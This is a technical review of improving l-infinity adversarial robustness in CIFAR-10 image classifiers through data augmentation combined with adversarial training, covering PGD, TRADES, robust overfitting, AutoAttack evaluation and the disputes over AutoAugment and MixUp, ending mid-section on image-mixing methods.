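# Improving l-infinity adversarial robustness with data augmentation

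## What l-infinity robustness is and why augmentation alone does not provide it

L-infinity adversarial robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep giving correct labels when an attacker changes every pixel value of an image by up to a small fixed amount. Ordinary classifiers lack it. A network that labels more than nine in ten unmodified test images correctly can fail on nearly all of them after changes that a person would not notice. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has altered to mislead it. Data augmentation, an older and more general practice, trains the network on randomly altered copies of its training images, such as shifted, mirrored or recoloured ones. Augmentation takes little compute and raises accuracy on unmodified images, but on its own it adds little if any robustness. When combined with adversarial training,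 it can either increase or reduce robustness.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities; Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks along similar lines. In the l-infinity setting any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, who knows the network and its weights and can compute gradients through it. What holds the attacker back is a budget, epsilon. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, the attacker must keep

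$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 values. The usual budget is 8/255 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which equals 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128, and each of the 3,072 values can change independently of the others. Values near the ends of the scale have less room, so a 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0.

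The permitted images fill a cube in 3,072 dimensions, centred on the original. Each of its 2^3072 corners is 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 from the original in straight-line (l2) distance. Many papers limit the l2 length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel value. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses a common l2 budget of 128/255, about 0.50, alongside 8/255 for l-infinity. Robustness at that l2 budget is weak evidence of robustness in the cube, whose corners are about three and a half times as far away.

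A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. An attack can miss changes within the budget that would cause errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Most papers therefore report results under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks.

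### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, normally cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change to the image. Training does the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this loss as small as possible. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change can cause a large loss, whichever method the attacker uses.

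Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. Starting from a random point in the cube, PGD repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts every entry back to the range from −epsilon to +epsilon. Implementations also cut the resulting pixel values back to the valid scale. The update uses only the sign of the gradient because, under an l-infinity budget, every value can move a full step without using up any other value's allowance. Take the pixel value of 120 again, with a random start of +3 and a step of 2. If its gradient stays positive, it goes from 123 to 125 and 127, and then would reach 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is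 the cheap ancestor of PGD: a single step of size epsilon from the original image.

PGD might get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. They found many separate maxima, far apart from one another, with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Training on PGD examples gave them 46 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their white-box iterative attack, and later methods have done much better.

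TRADES is the main alternative to the plain min-max loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within epsilon of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. The loss gives each kind of error its own term. Zhang and colleagues derive it for two classes. For many classes, the form in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) leads to this loss for a labelled image:

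$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of an unstable prediction; raising it usually costs some clean accuracy. The second term contains no label at all. It asks for the same prediction throughout the cube, right or wrong, and leaves correctness to the first term.

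At $\delta = 0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly perturbed image or it will never move. The divergence is also asymmetric, and some code puts the clean prediction first, so it helps to check the argument order before comparing two implementations at the same $\beta$.

Augmentation enters this procedure at a definite place. One training step runs as follows:

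1. Draw a batch of images and augment them at random. The baseline is pad-and-crop: pad each image by 4 pixels on every side, cut out a random 32 by 32 window, and usually mirror half of the images.
2. Attack the augmented images with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images or, for TRADES, on the augmented images and their perturbed copies together.
4. Update the weights.

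The order follows from the objective, in which $x$ is the image about to enter the network and the budget is measured from $x$. If the attack comes before the augmentation, the augmentation alters the perturbation. Multiplying brightness by 1.25 turns a perturbation of 8/255 into 10/255, which exceeds the budget. Blending two attacked images equally halves each perturbation. A crop removes part of the perturbation and shifts the rest to positions it was not computed for. In all of these cases, the network no longer trains on anything close to the worst case. Normalizing before the attack can cause a related error if the budget is not rescaled. If the pipeline divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.125 in the new units, and code that still uses 0.031 trains against perturbations a quarter of the intended size.

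Most networks in this literature are residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 gives the depth. Wide ResNets (WRNs) have more channels per layer. WRN-28-10 has depth 28, width factor 10 and 36 million weights, while WRN-70-16 has 267 million weights. Many recipes use weight averaging, which means evaluating a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights.

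### Why random variation misses the worst case

Ordinary augmentation performs only the first of the four steps. The effect of skipping the other three can be seen in a simple linear classifier, which computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts the class from the sign of $s$. Suppose each of its 3,072 weights has magnitude 0.01, with some positive and some negative.

An attacker who wants to lower the score moves every pixel value by epsilon against the sign of its weight. All 3,072 contributions point the same way, and the score falls by

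3072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now replace the attacker with uniform noise of the same budget, so that each value moves by a random amount between −epsilon and +epsilon. One such value has a standard deviation of epsilon/√3. The contributions mostly cancel, and since their variances add, the score shifts by a standard deviation of

√3072 × 0.01 × (8/255)/√3 ≈ 0.010.

The attacker thus moves the score √(3 × 3072) = 96 times as far as one standard deviation of the noise. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixel values and doesn't depend on the budget or the size of the weights. The attacker can easily flip an image with a score of 0.5, but noise would need a fluctuation of about 50 standard deviations to do the same. Even a tenth of the worst-case shift is 9.6 standard deviations, and the probability that one noisy copy gets that far is below 10^-20, so no realistic training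 run will contain such a copy.

Equal weights give the largest ratio. In general, the ratio is √3 times the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is about 77 for normally distributed weights and 1.7 for a classifier that relies on a single pixel value, so noise approximates an attack well only when the classifier uses very little of the image.

The two kinds of training also penalise the weights differently. The attack lowers the score in favour of the correct class by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training penalises that sum. Training with noise amounts, in expectation, to a penalty on the squared weights, as Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 (cited in Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019, *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*). With squared error, the penalty in the example is about 0.0001, which is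 unlikely to remove a vulnerability of 0.96.

Deep networks are not linear, but Mądry and colleagues found the same gap between random and chosen points in the networks they examined. Along the straight line between two maxima that PGD had found around an image, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher throughout than at a random point of the cube. Random sampling misses the harmful changes even though they are not isolated points.

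### How many noisy copies would be enough

Training on enough augmented images might make up for not training against an attack. Rajput and colleagues study this theoretically, using random noise of a fixed l2 length $r$ as the augmentation. They measure a classifier's margin, the smallest l2 distance from a training image to the decision boundary, and consider the classifier with the smallest margin among those that fit all the original and augmented data. A change to a training image that is shorter than the margin cannot change the classifier's prediction, whatever method the attacker uses.

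For linear classifiers on separable data, they prove that with probability at least $1-\eta$ the margin is no greater than

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M + 2\ln(1/\eta)}{d}}$$

where $M$ is the total number of noisy copies and $d$ the number of dimensions. The dimension of CIFAR-10 gives a feel for this bound. Two hundred passes over 50,000 images, with fresh noise each time, make 10 million copies. At 99 percent confidence the guaranteed margin is then at most 12 percent of the noise length. Raising that ceiling to half the noise length would take on the order of 10^165 copies.

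Making the noise much longer than the desired margin avoids the exponential. Rajput and colleagues show that a number of copies polynomial in the dimension then suffices for a constant fraction of the best possible margin, provided the noise is not so long that the classes overlap. Their construction uses on the order of $d^2$ copies of each image, which for CIFAR-10 would be 9.4 million. With noise about ten times as long as the best possible margin, the formula guarantees roughly 18 percent of that margin, if 9.4 million copies satisfy the theorem's unspecified constant. One does not know the best margin beforehand, however, and so cannot set the noise length with confidence.

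The results extend to some nonlinear classifiers, those that give a single label to everything lying between nearby training points of the same class. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do this under suitable conditions, but whether a deep network does is an empirical question. The results also describe the worst classifier that fits the data, and gradient descent may find a better one. The theorems on random augmentation cover only noise. Rajput and colleagues leave crops, flips and rotations as an open question, because these transformations can move an image a long way in l2 distance. The theory shows that adding small random noise, in practical amounts, does not guarantee robustness to perturbations of about the same size.

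### MixUp without adversarial training

MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, has stronger theoretical support. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that, to second order, the MixUp loss equals the ordinary loss plus three terms that penalise the slope and curvature of the network's output with respect to the input. It then proves, for two-class logistic regression and for ReLU networks whose output scales with the input, that this approximate MixUp loss is an upper bound on a second-order approximation of the adversarial loss, provided that the classifier already fits its training data. The proof concerns an l2 attacker with budget $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt{d}$, but it also covers an l-infinity attacker with budget $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}$, because every change that attacker can make fits inside the l2 budget.

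Everything then depends on how large $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}$ is. The formula is

$$\epsilon_{\text{mix}} = R \cdot c_x \cdot \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda].$$

The factor $c_x$ is a lower limit on the root-mean-square pixel value of the images. I assume it is 0.5, which is generous for a set that includes dark images. The last factor is the average share of the second image under an adjusted mixing distribution, and it equals 1/3 for the common uniform choice of mixing weight. $R$ is the smallest absolute cosine, over all training images, between an image and the network's gradient at that image. With these values, $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}$ is $R/6$, so $R$ would have to be at least 0.19 to cover the usual 8/255.

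Zhang and colleagues measured $R$ in a small network trained on 100 points in ten dimensions, where it rose from about 0.00002 to 0.061. A value of 0.061 would correspond to a budget of 2.6/255. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine between an image and an unrelated gradient would typically be only 0.018, which gives a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one. These figures are rough because training tends to increase the alignment and many images do better than the minimum. They still suggest protection against small changes only, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret their theorem.

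Their experiment has a similar scope. They trained two WRN-16-8 networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, one with MixUp and one without, and attacked 1,000 test images with FGSM. The MixUp network resisted the attack better. But FGSM takes a single step along the gradient at the original image, and MixUp shrinks that gradient. The loss can still rise sharply a short distance from the image, and a multi-step attack can find that rise. Zhang and colleagues left multi-step attacks, and the combination of MixUp with adversarial training, to later work.

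### Augmented networks under PGD

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020), in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without adversarial training. They varied the probability of augmenting each image from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three random seeds per setting. Each network used one kind of augmentation: classical transformations (flips, crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees, and changes of brightness, contrast and saturation), MixUp, or synthetic images from one of two generative adversarial networks (GANs). They then attacked the networks using PGD with 10 or 100 iterations, at l2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 and l-infinity budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. The smallest l-infinity budget is just under 8/255.

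Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Classical augmentation gave the lowest error on unmodified images, 5.39 percent at its best setting. MixUp also lowered the clean error, though by less, but the MixUp networks had the highest error under all ten attacks. Under the l-infinity attacks, applying MixUp more often raised the error, while applying classical augmentation more often lowered it. The GAN images hardly changed clean accuracy and left the networks less vulnerable than MixUp did.

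The differences in vulnerability between augmentations shrank as the l2 attacks grew stronger, because all of the networks were failing. Under l2 attacks with 100 iterations, even classical augmentation raised the error as the probability of applying it increased. An augmentation that looks protective after 10 PGD steps may only be slowing the attack down.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no attack. They draw 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from each image and count how often the predicted label changes. MixUp networks again did worst around test images, so the measure may be useful for ranking similar networks. They also treat the count, in high dimension, as an estimate of the probability that some point within the distance changes the label. The linear classifier above is a counterexample. For an image with a score of 0.5, random points almost never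 change the label, but some permitted change certainly does.

The two MixUp results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests, FGSM on SVHN and PGD on CIFAR-10. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also point out that they applied MixUp alone, whereas the original MixUp experiments, which also reported robustness to FGSM, combined it with classical augmentation. The PGD results are the relevant ones for a multi-step l-infinity attacker, and they give no reason to rely on MixUp as a defence. They also give no reason to drop it from adversarial training, since none of these networks had been trained against an attack. Rebuffi and colleagues later found that MixUp gave a small gain in robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training and weight averaging.

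## Setting up a baseline and a reliable test

An augmentation is worth adding to adversarial training only if it beats the simplest recipe that works. That recipe is PGD adversarial training with random horizontal flips, pad-and-crop and early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images rather than the last one. Early stopping matters because adversarially trained networks usually lose robustness late in training. Many augmentations slow this loss, so they look like a large improvement over a baseline that has trained for too long, even if early stopping alone would have done as well.

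### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the standard account of how adversarially trained models lose robust accuracy as training continues, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Their CIFAR-10 settings have become the usual ones: 200 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and a training attack of 10 PGD steps of size 2/255. When they trained a WRN-28-10 this way, its robust test accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8 percent shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6 percent by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy rose by half a percentage point over the same period, so anyone who monitors only clean accuracy will miss the problem.

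The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. In the table, the end value is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published ResNet-50. Its robust accuracy still fluctuated by several points between epochs, so the ImageNet row is the least precise.

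Larger networks and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent overfitting. Doubling the width of the WRN-28-10 raised robust accuracy to 58.2 percent at the best checkpoint and 51.2 percent at the end of training, so the gap between the two stayed almost as wide as before. Smoother schedules produced smoother curves with lower peaks. TRADES also overfitted, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9 to 49.4 percent when Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7 percent under the 20-step attack from the TRADES experiments, compared with the published 56.6 percent for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress in training methods was therefore due to when training stopped.

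These peaks were found using the test images, which a practitioner should not rely on to choose a checkpoint. Rice and colleagues checked whether held-out images could be used instead. They set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 that applies normalization and activation before each convolution. The checkpoint that did best on the held-out images had 53.1 percent robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

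A later measurement of the same baseline is a better reference because it uses the stronger AutoAttack. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) reports that the PreAct ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, had 48.21 percent robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and 42.46 percent at the end of training. Clean accuracy rose from 82.50 to 83.99 percent over the same period.

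Even these figures don't carry over exactly to other code. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on the same data, and Li and Spratling say they adopted those training settings. Yet Tack and colleagues measured an average of 40.71 percent at the end of training over five seeds, 1.75 points lower. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.3 points in both cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two groups ran AutoAttack from different software libraries, and their training code may differ in ways that neither describes. Since the gains claimed for many augmentations are one or two points, the baseline has to be measured with the same code as the candidate rather than taken from a published table.

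### What flips and crops already contribute

The baseline, pad-and-crop, is itself an augmentation and greatly improves robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging, and got 42.27 percent robust accuracy with no augmentation and 53.66 percent with pad-and-crop. No later image transformation adds nearly as much on top of pad-and-crop on this dataset.

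Early stopping can't close the 11.4-point gap, because Rebuffi and colleagues already used it for both networks. A likely reason is that the unaugmented network starts to overfit too soon. Tack and colleagues removed flips and crops from the baseline one at a time, and each removal lowered robust accuracy and made the overfitting worse. Without either, robust accuracy improved only during the first 5 percent of training (about 10 of 200 epochs), so the best checkpoint came from a network that had barely started to learn.

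### Why robustness needs more data

Overfitting to this degree suggests that 50,000 images are too few for the task. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can need far more examples than clean accuracy in a model simple enough to analyse. There are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ in $d$ dimensions. Each example is its class mean plus Gaussian noise:

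$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

Schmidt and colleagues chose a noise level at which one training example is enough for high clean accuracy. At that noise level, robustness to an l-infinity attacker requires significantly more examples. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the requirement as $n = \Omega(\sqrt{d})$, so the number of examples $n$ must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the dimension $d$.

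A numerical example shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose the data has 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, every entry of the class mean is +1 or −1, and the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. With one training example, each weight is the correct value of ±1 plus an error of standard deviation 5. These errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 3,072 terms for an unmodified test example. The score in favour of the correct class averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, which gives a clean accuracy of roughly 98 percent.

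If an attacker can move each value by up to 0.5, the attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier linear example. The weight errors cannot cancel in that sum. The score drops by about 6,250, twice its average, and robust accuracy is about 1 percent. Averaging 16 training examples shrinks the error in each weight to 1.25. The attack then lowers the score by only about 2,000, and robust accuracy reaches roughly 99 percent. The attacker therefore exploits weight errors that hardly affect clean accuracy, and only more data reduces them.

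The square-root law doesn't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need, because real images aren't Gaussian and deep networks aren't linear. Li and Spratling also cite two other papers which prove that extra data can hurt generalization in certain simplified adversarial settings. A cropped or recoloured copy of an image is not a new independent example, so it is an open question how far augmentation can make up for the missing data.

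### The early negative findings

Rice and colleagues added two augmentations, Cutout and MixUp, to the baseline for the PreAct ResNet-18. For Cutout, which blanks out a square patch of the image, they tried patch lengths from 2 to 20 pixels. For MixUp, which blends images, they varied the parameter that controls the strength of the blending from 0.2 to 2.0. At the best settings, Cutout ended training with 51.2 percent robust accuracy and MixUp with 50.9 percent, both below the 53.1 percent that the baseline reached with early stopping. With weaker settings the network still overfit, and with stronger ones it could not fit the data well.

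Early stopping helped the augmented networks too, but only to about the level of the baseline. The best Cutout checkpoint had 53.3 percent robust accuracy, the same as the best baseline checkpoint, and the best MixUp checkpoint had 53.7. The only clear gain came from adding 500,000 real photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the best checkpoint to 59.8 percent. This fits the theory that robust learning is limited by a lack of data.

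According to Rebuffi and colleagues, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) and *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) also could not raise robustness with stronger augmentation. Li and Spratling report that MixUp beat the early-stopped baseline by less than 0.4 points in the experiments of Rice and Wu and their coauthors.

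These experiments show that particular augmentations did not raise peak robustness when added to an otherwise unchanged procedure, but they don't rule out that augmentation can help. Rebuffi and colleagues later got clear gains by adding weight averaging, and Li and Spratling did so with better-chosen transformations alone. The early results still set the right standard for claiming a gain, which is that the augmented network has to beat the best checkpoint of the baseline.

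### What AutoAttack tests

Meeting that standard requires measuring robust accuracy to within about one percentage point, and PGD alone isn't that precise. Rice and colleagues attacked the same early-stopped WRN-28-10 with two versions of PGD and got 57.7 percent robust accuracy with one and 56.8 percent with the other. The result depends on the step size, number of steps, starting points and loss, and people testing their own defence have little incentive to look for the settings that lower accuracy the most.

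*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adapts as the attack proceeds. It guards against an overestimate that comes merely from a badly chosen step.
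- APGD-DLR replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio. It catches networks on which the gradient of the cross-entropy is useless.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It can therefore succeed where climbing the loss leads nowhere.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It sees only the network's outputs and needs no gradient at all.

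The second loss needs some explanation. Logits are the scores $z_i$ that a network gives the classes before it turns them into probabilities. If a network multiplies all its logits by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the probability of the predicted class gets so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. The difference of logits ratio is

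$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The multiplier appears above and below the line and cancels. For a correctly classified image with logits of 10, 5 and 2, the ratio is −5/8, and for logits of 10,000, 5,000 and 2,000 it is still −5/8. In the standard version of AutoAttack, this attack also aims at particular wrong classes in turn, which finds errors that an undirected attack overlooks.

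Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining such different attacks. One attack may fail almost completely against some classifiers, but in Croce and Hein's tests at least one of the others always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates also often succeed on different images, so counting an image as lost if any attack breaks it gives a lower and more accurate estimate of robustness.

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the attacks one after another on a WRN-70-16 they had trained with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. Robust accuracy was 62.65 percent after APGD-CE and 60.07 percent after the targeted APGD attack, and FAB and Square Attack broke no further images. A WRN-28-10 trained the same way lost 3.4 points to the targeted attack and none to the last two. On networks like these, most of the extra strength over PGD comes from the targeted attack, and the last two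 serve mainly to check that the gradients aren't misleading.

Rebuffi and colleagues used a slightly different combination of attacks for most of their other figures, including the comparison with no augmentation. They ran the two APGD attacks, followed by MultiTargeted, another PGD attack that aims at each wrong class. On the WRN-28-10, this combination gave 57.50 percent and AutoAttack gave 57.61 percent, so readers can compare the two kinds of result directly.

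AutoAttack became the common standard through RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defence models on it. The leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known value, which can be lower if another attack has reduced accuracy further. An AutoAttack result is therefore an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy.

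### The AutoAugment dispute

The choice of test decided one of the main disagreements about augmentation. AutoAugment is a collection of colour changes and distortions, such as rotation and shearing, that an automatic search selected for ordinary training. Its original form also includes flips, pad-and-crop and a 16 by 16 pixel Cutout patch. Tack and colleagues adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with it. They used 100 steps of PGD to measure robust accuracy at the end of training, which was 44.86 percent for the baseline, 49.95 percent with Cutout added and 55.18 percent with the full AutoAugment.

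Early stopping alone would have recovered 7.8 of the 10.3 points that seemed to overturn the negative findings, because the same baseline had 52.67 percent at its best checkpoint. That leaves a gain of 2.5 points for AutoAugment, assuming the PGD evaluation is reliable. Tack and colleagues reported AutoAttack results only for networks that combined AutoAugment with their main contribution, a penalty on inconsistent predictions.

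Li and Spratling repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and added a much smaller network, WRN-34-1. Their results are averages of three runs.

| Network | Augmentation | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | flips and pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| WRN-34-1 | flips and pad-and-crop | 45.11% | 43.84% |
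| WRN-34-1 | AutoAugment | 42.62% | 43.28% |

On the larger network, AutoAugment's final checkpoint was only half a point above the baseline's best checkpoint. The standard deviations between runs were 0.22 and 0.57 points, so this difference could well be chance. Li and Spratling concluded that the large gain under PGD was "false security".

That criticism is fair for peak robustness but too harsh on the rest of the claim. When both networks train to the end, AutoAugment still leads by more than 6 points under AutoAttack. Tack and colleagues were right that it greatly reduces robust overfitting on this network, though it doesn't help much more than early stopping does.

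On the small network, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points at the best checkpoint and 0.6 at the end of training, probably because its transformations are too hard for a network with so little capacity. PGD didn't reveal this drop, since late in training the AutoAugment network scored above the baseline under PGD here too. PGD was also unreliable for choosing a checkpoint, because the one with the highest robust accuracy under PGD did worse under AutoAttack than the network at the end of training.

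The name "AutoAugment" is another source of the dispute. Gowal and his coauthors found that even the best robust accuracy with AutoAugment was below the baseline. Li and Spratling suspect that some researchers use the name for the colour and shape transformations only, without Cutout or the crops, and that differences in network size and training settings add to the confusion. A report on an augmentation should therefore list every transformation in the pipeline, in order.

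### Checking a new result

A comparison that avoids these errors can run as follows.

1. Set aside at least 1,000 training images before any tuning, and never augment or train on them.
2. Train the baseline and the candidate with the same code, network, schedule and training attack, using at least three seeds for each.
3. After every epoch, measure robust accuracy on the held-out images with a short PGD attack. Save the best checkpoint and the final network.
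4. Choose the strength of the augmentation and all other settings on the held-out images.
5. Run AutoAttack on the full test set for both saved networks of each run. Report robust and clean accuracy with the spread between seeds.
6. Compare best with best and end with end.

PGD is adequate for step 3 in most cases, and running AutoAttack at every epoch would take a lot of compute. But selecting by PGD accuracy can lead to the wrong checkpoint, so it's worth running AutoAttack on the held-out images occasionally. Li and Spratling ran it on the test set every ten epochs when they investigated AutoAugment, and the PGD and AutoAttack curves showed different trends.

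When robust accuracy is near 50 percent, its standard error from sampling is 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on the full 10,000-image test set. Differences between checkpoints are more reliable than this because all checkpoints are tested on the same images, but 1,000 images are still too few to reliably rank ten variants that are within a point of one another. Results also vary between training seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points and each setting has three runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.25 points, so confirming a gain below half a point takes more runs.

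The remaining danger is gradient masking, where a network still has adversarial examples within the budget but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. Tack and colleagues seem to have run into this when they tried a different form of their consistency penalty with TRADES. Robust accuracy rose from 50.83 to 53.58 percent under PGD but fell from 46.32 to 43.25 percent under AutoAttack. That network's average confidence on unmodified images was only 0.37, while their other networks stayed above 0.56. They suspect the very low confidence made it vulnerable to AutoAttack. A practitioner who tested only with PGD would have adopted the change without seeing that it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by three points.

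The clearest warning is therefore a much wider gap between PGD and AutoAttack for the candidate than for the baseline. Another warning is Square Attack breaking many images that survived the gradient attacks, since it uses less information and should not do better. Rebuffi and colleagues ran two more checks on their WRN-70-16. They raised the budget step by step to 64/255, and robust accuracy fell steadily, as it should when the attack works. They also varied the number of attack steps from 5 to 1,000, and robust accuracy stopped changing after about 50 steps. If it had kept falling, the shorter attacks would have been too weak to trust.

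Tack and colleagues ran a transfer test, computing perturbations on a WRN-34-10 and applying them to the smaller network they were testing. The network trained with their consistency penalty kept 74.21 percent accuracy, compared with 56.38 percent under direct PGD. Direct attacks should do more damage than transferred ones, and the opposite result would be a strong sign of gradient masking. The expected result is little evidence against masking, however, because perturbations made for another network are often weak.

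Published "best" figures also need correcting, because some come from checkpoints selected on the test set. Li and Spratling selected their best checkpoints by running a 10-step PGD attack on the test set at every epoch, and they used this procedure for their main results. The baseline's 48.21 percent and the best-checkpoint values for AutoAugment therefore both depend on test-set selection. Tack and colleagues assumed no validation set, so they almost certainly selected their best checkpoints on test images too. Rebuffi and colleagues used 1,024 separate images to decide when to stop training and which of two runs to keep for each setting.

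Picking a checkpoint on the test set probably introduces little bias, since the effect was 0.2 points in the one direct comparison by Rice and colleagues. The bias can grow when researchers also use the same test images to choose the strength of an augmentation. In the AutoAugment dispute, the bias favoured the baseline, because its best value came from a checkpoint selected on the test set, while the 48.71 percent for AutoAugment was measured at the end of training, with no checkpoint selection.

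## Choosing which image transformations to use

The best-supported addition to pad-and-crop on CIFAR-10 is CutMix combined with weight averaging. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44 to 57.50 percent. In the same experiments, MixUp and the automatic augmentation policies added roughly one point, and a few common colour operations made the network clearly less robust.

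### What each transformation does

Cutout hides part of an image and keeps its label. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) chose a random pixel as the centre of a square and set every value in the square to zero, which is the average colour once the data is normalized. The square may extend past the border of the image, which leaves some images almost fully visible. DeVries and Taylor found this critical to good performance, though keeping the square inside the image worked about as well if only half of the images received one.

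MixUp, CutMix and SmoothMix each combine two images, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and all three fit one formula:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \bar{m}\,y_A + (1-\bar{m})\,y_B$$

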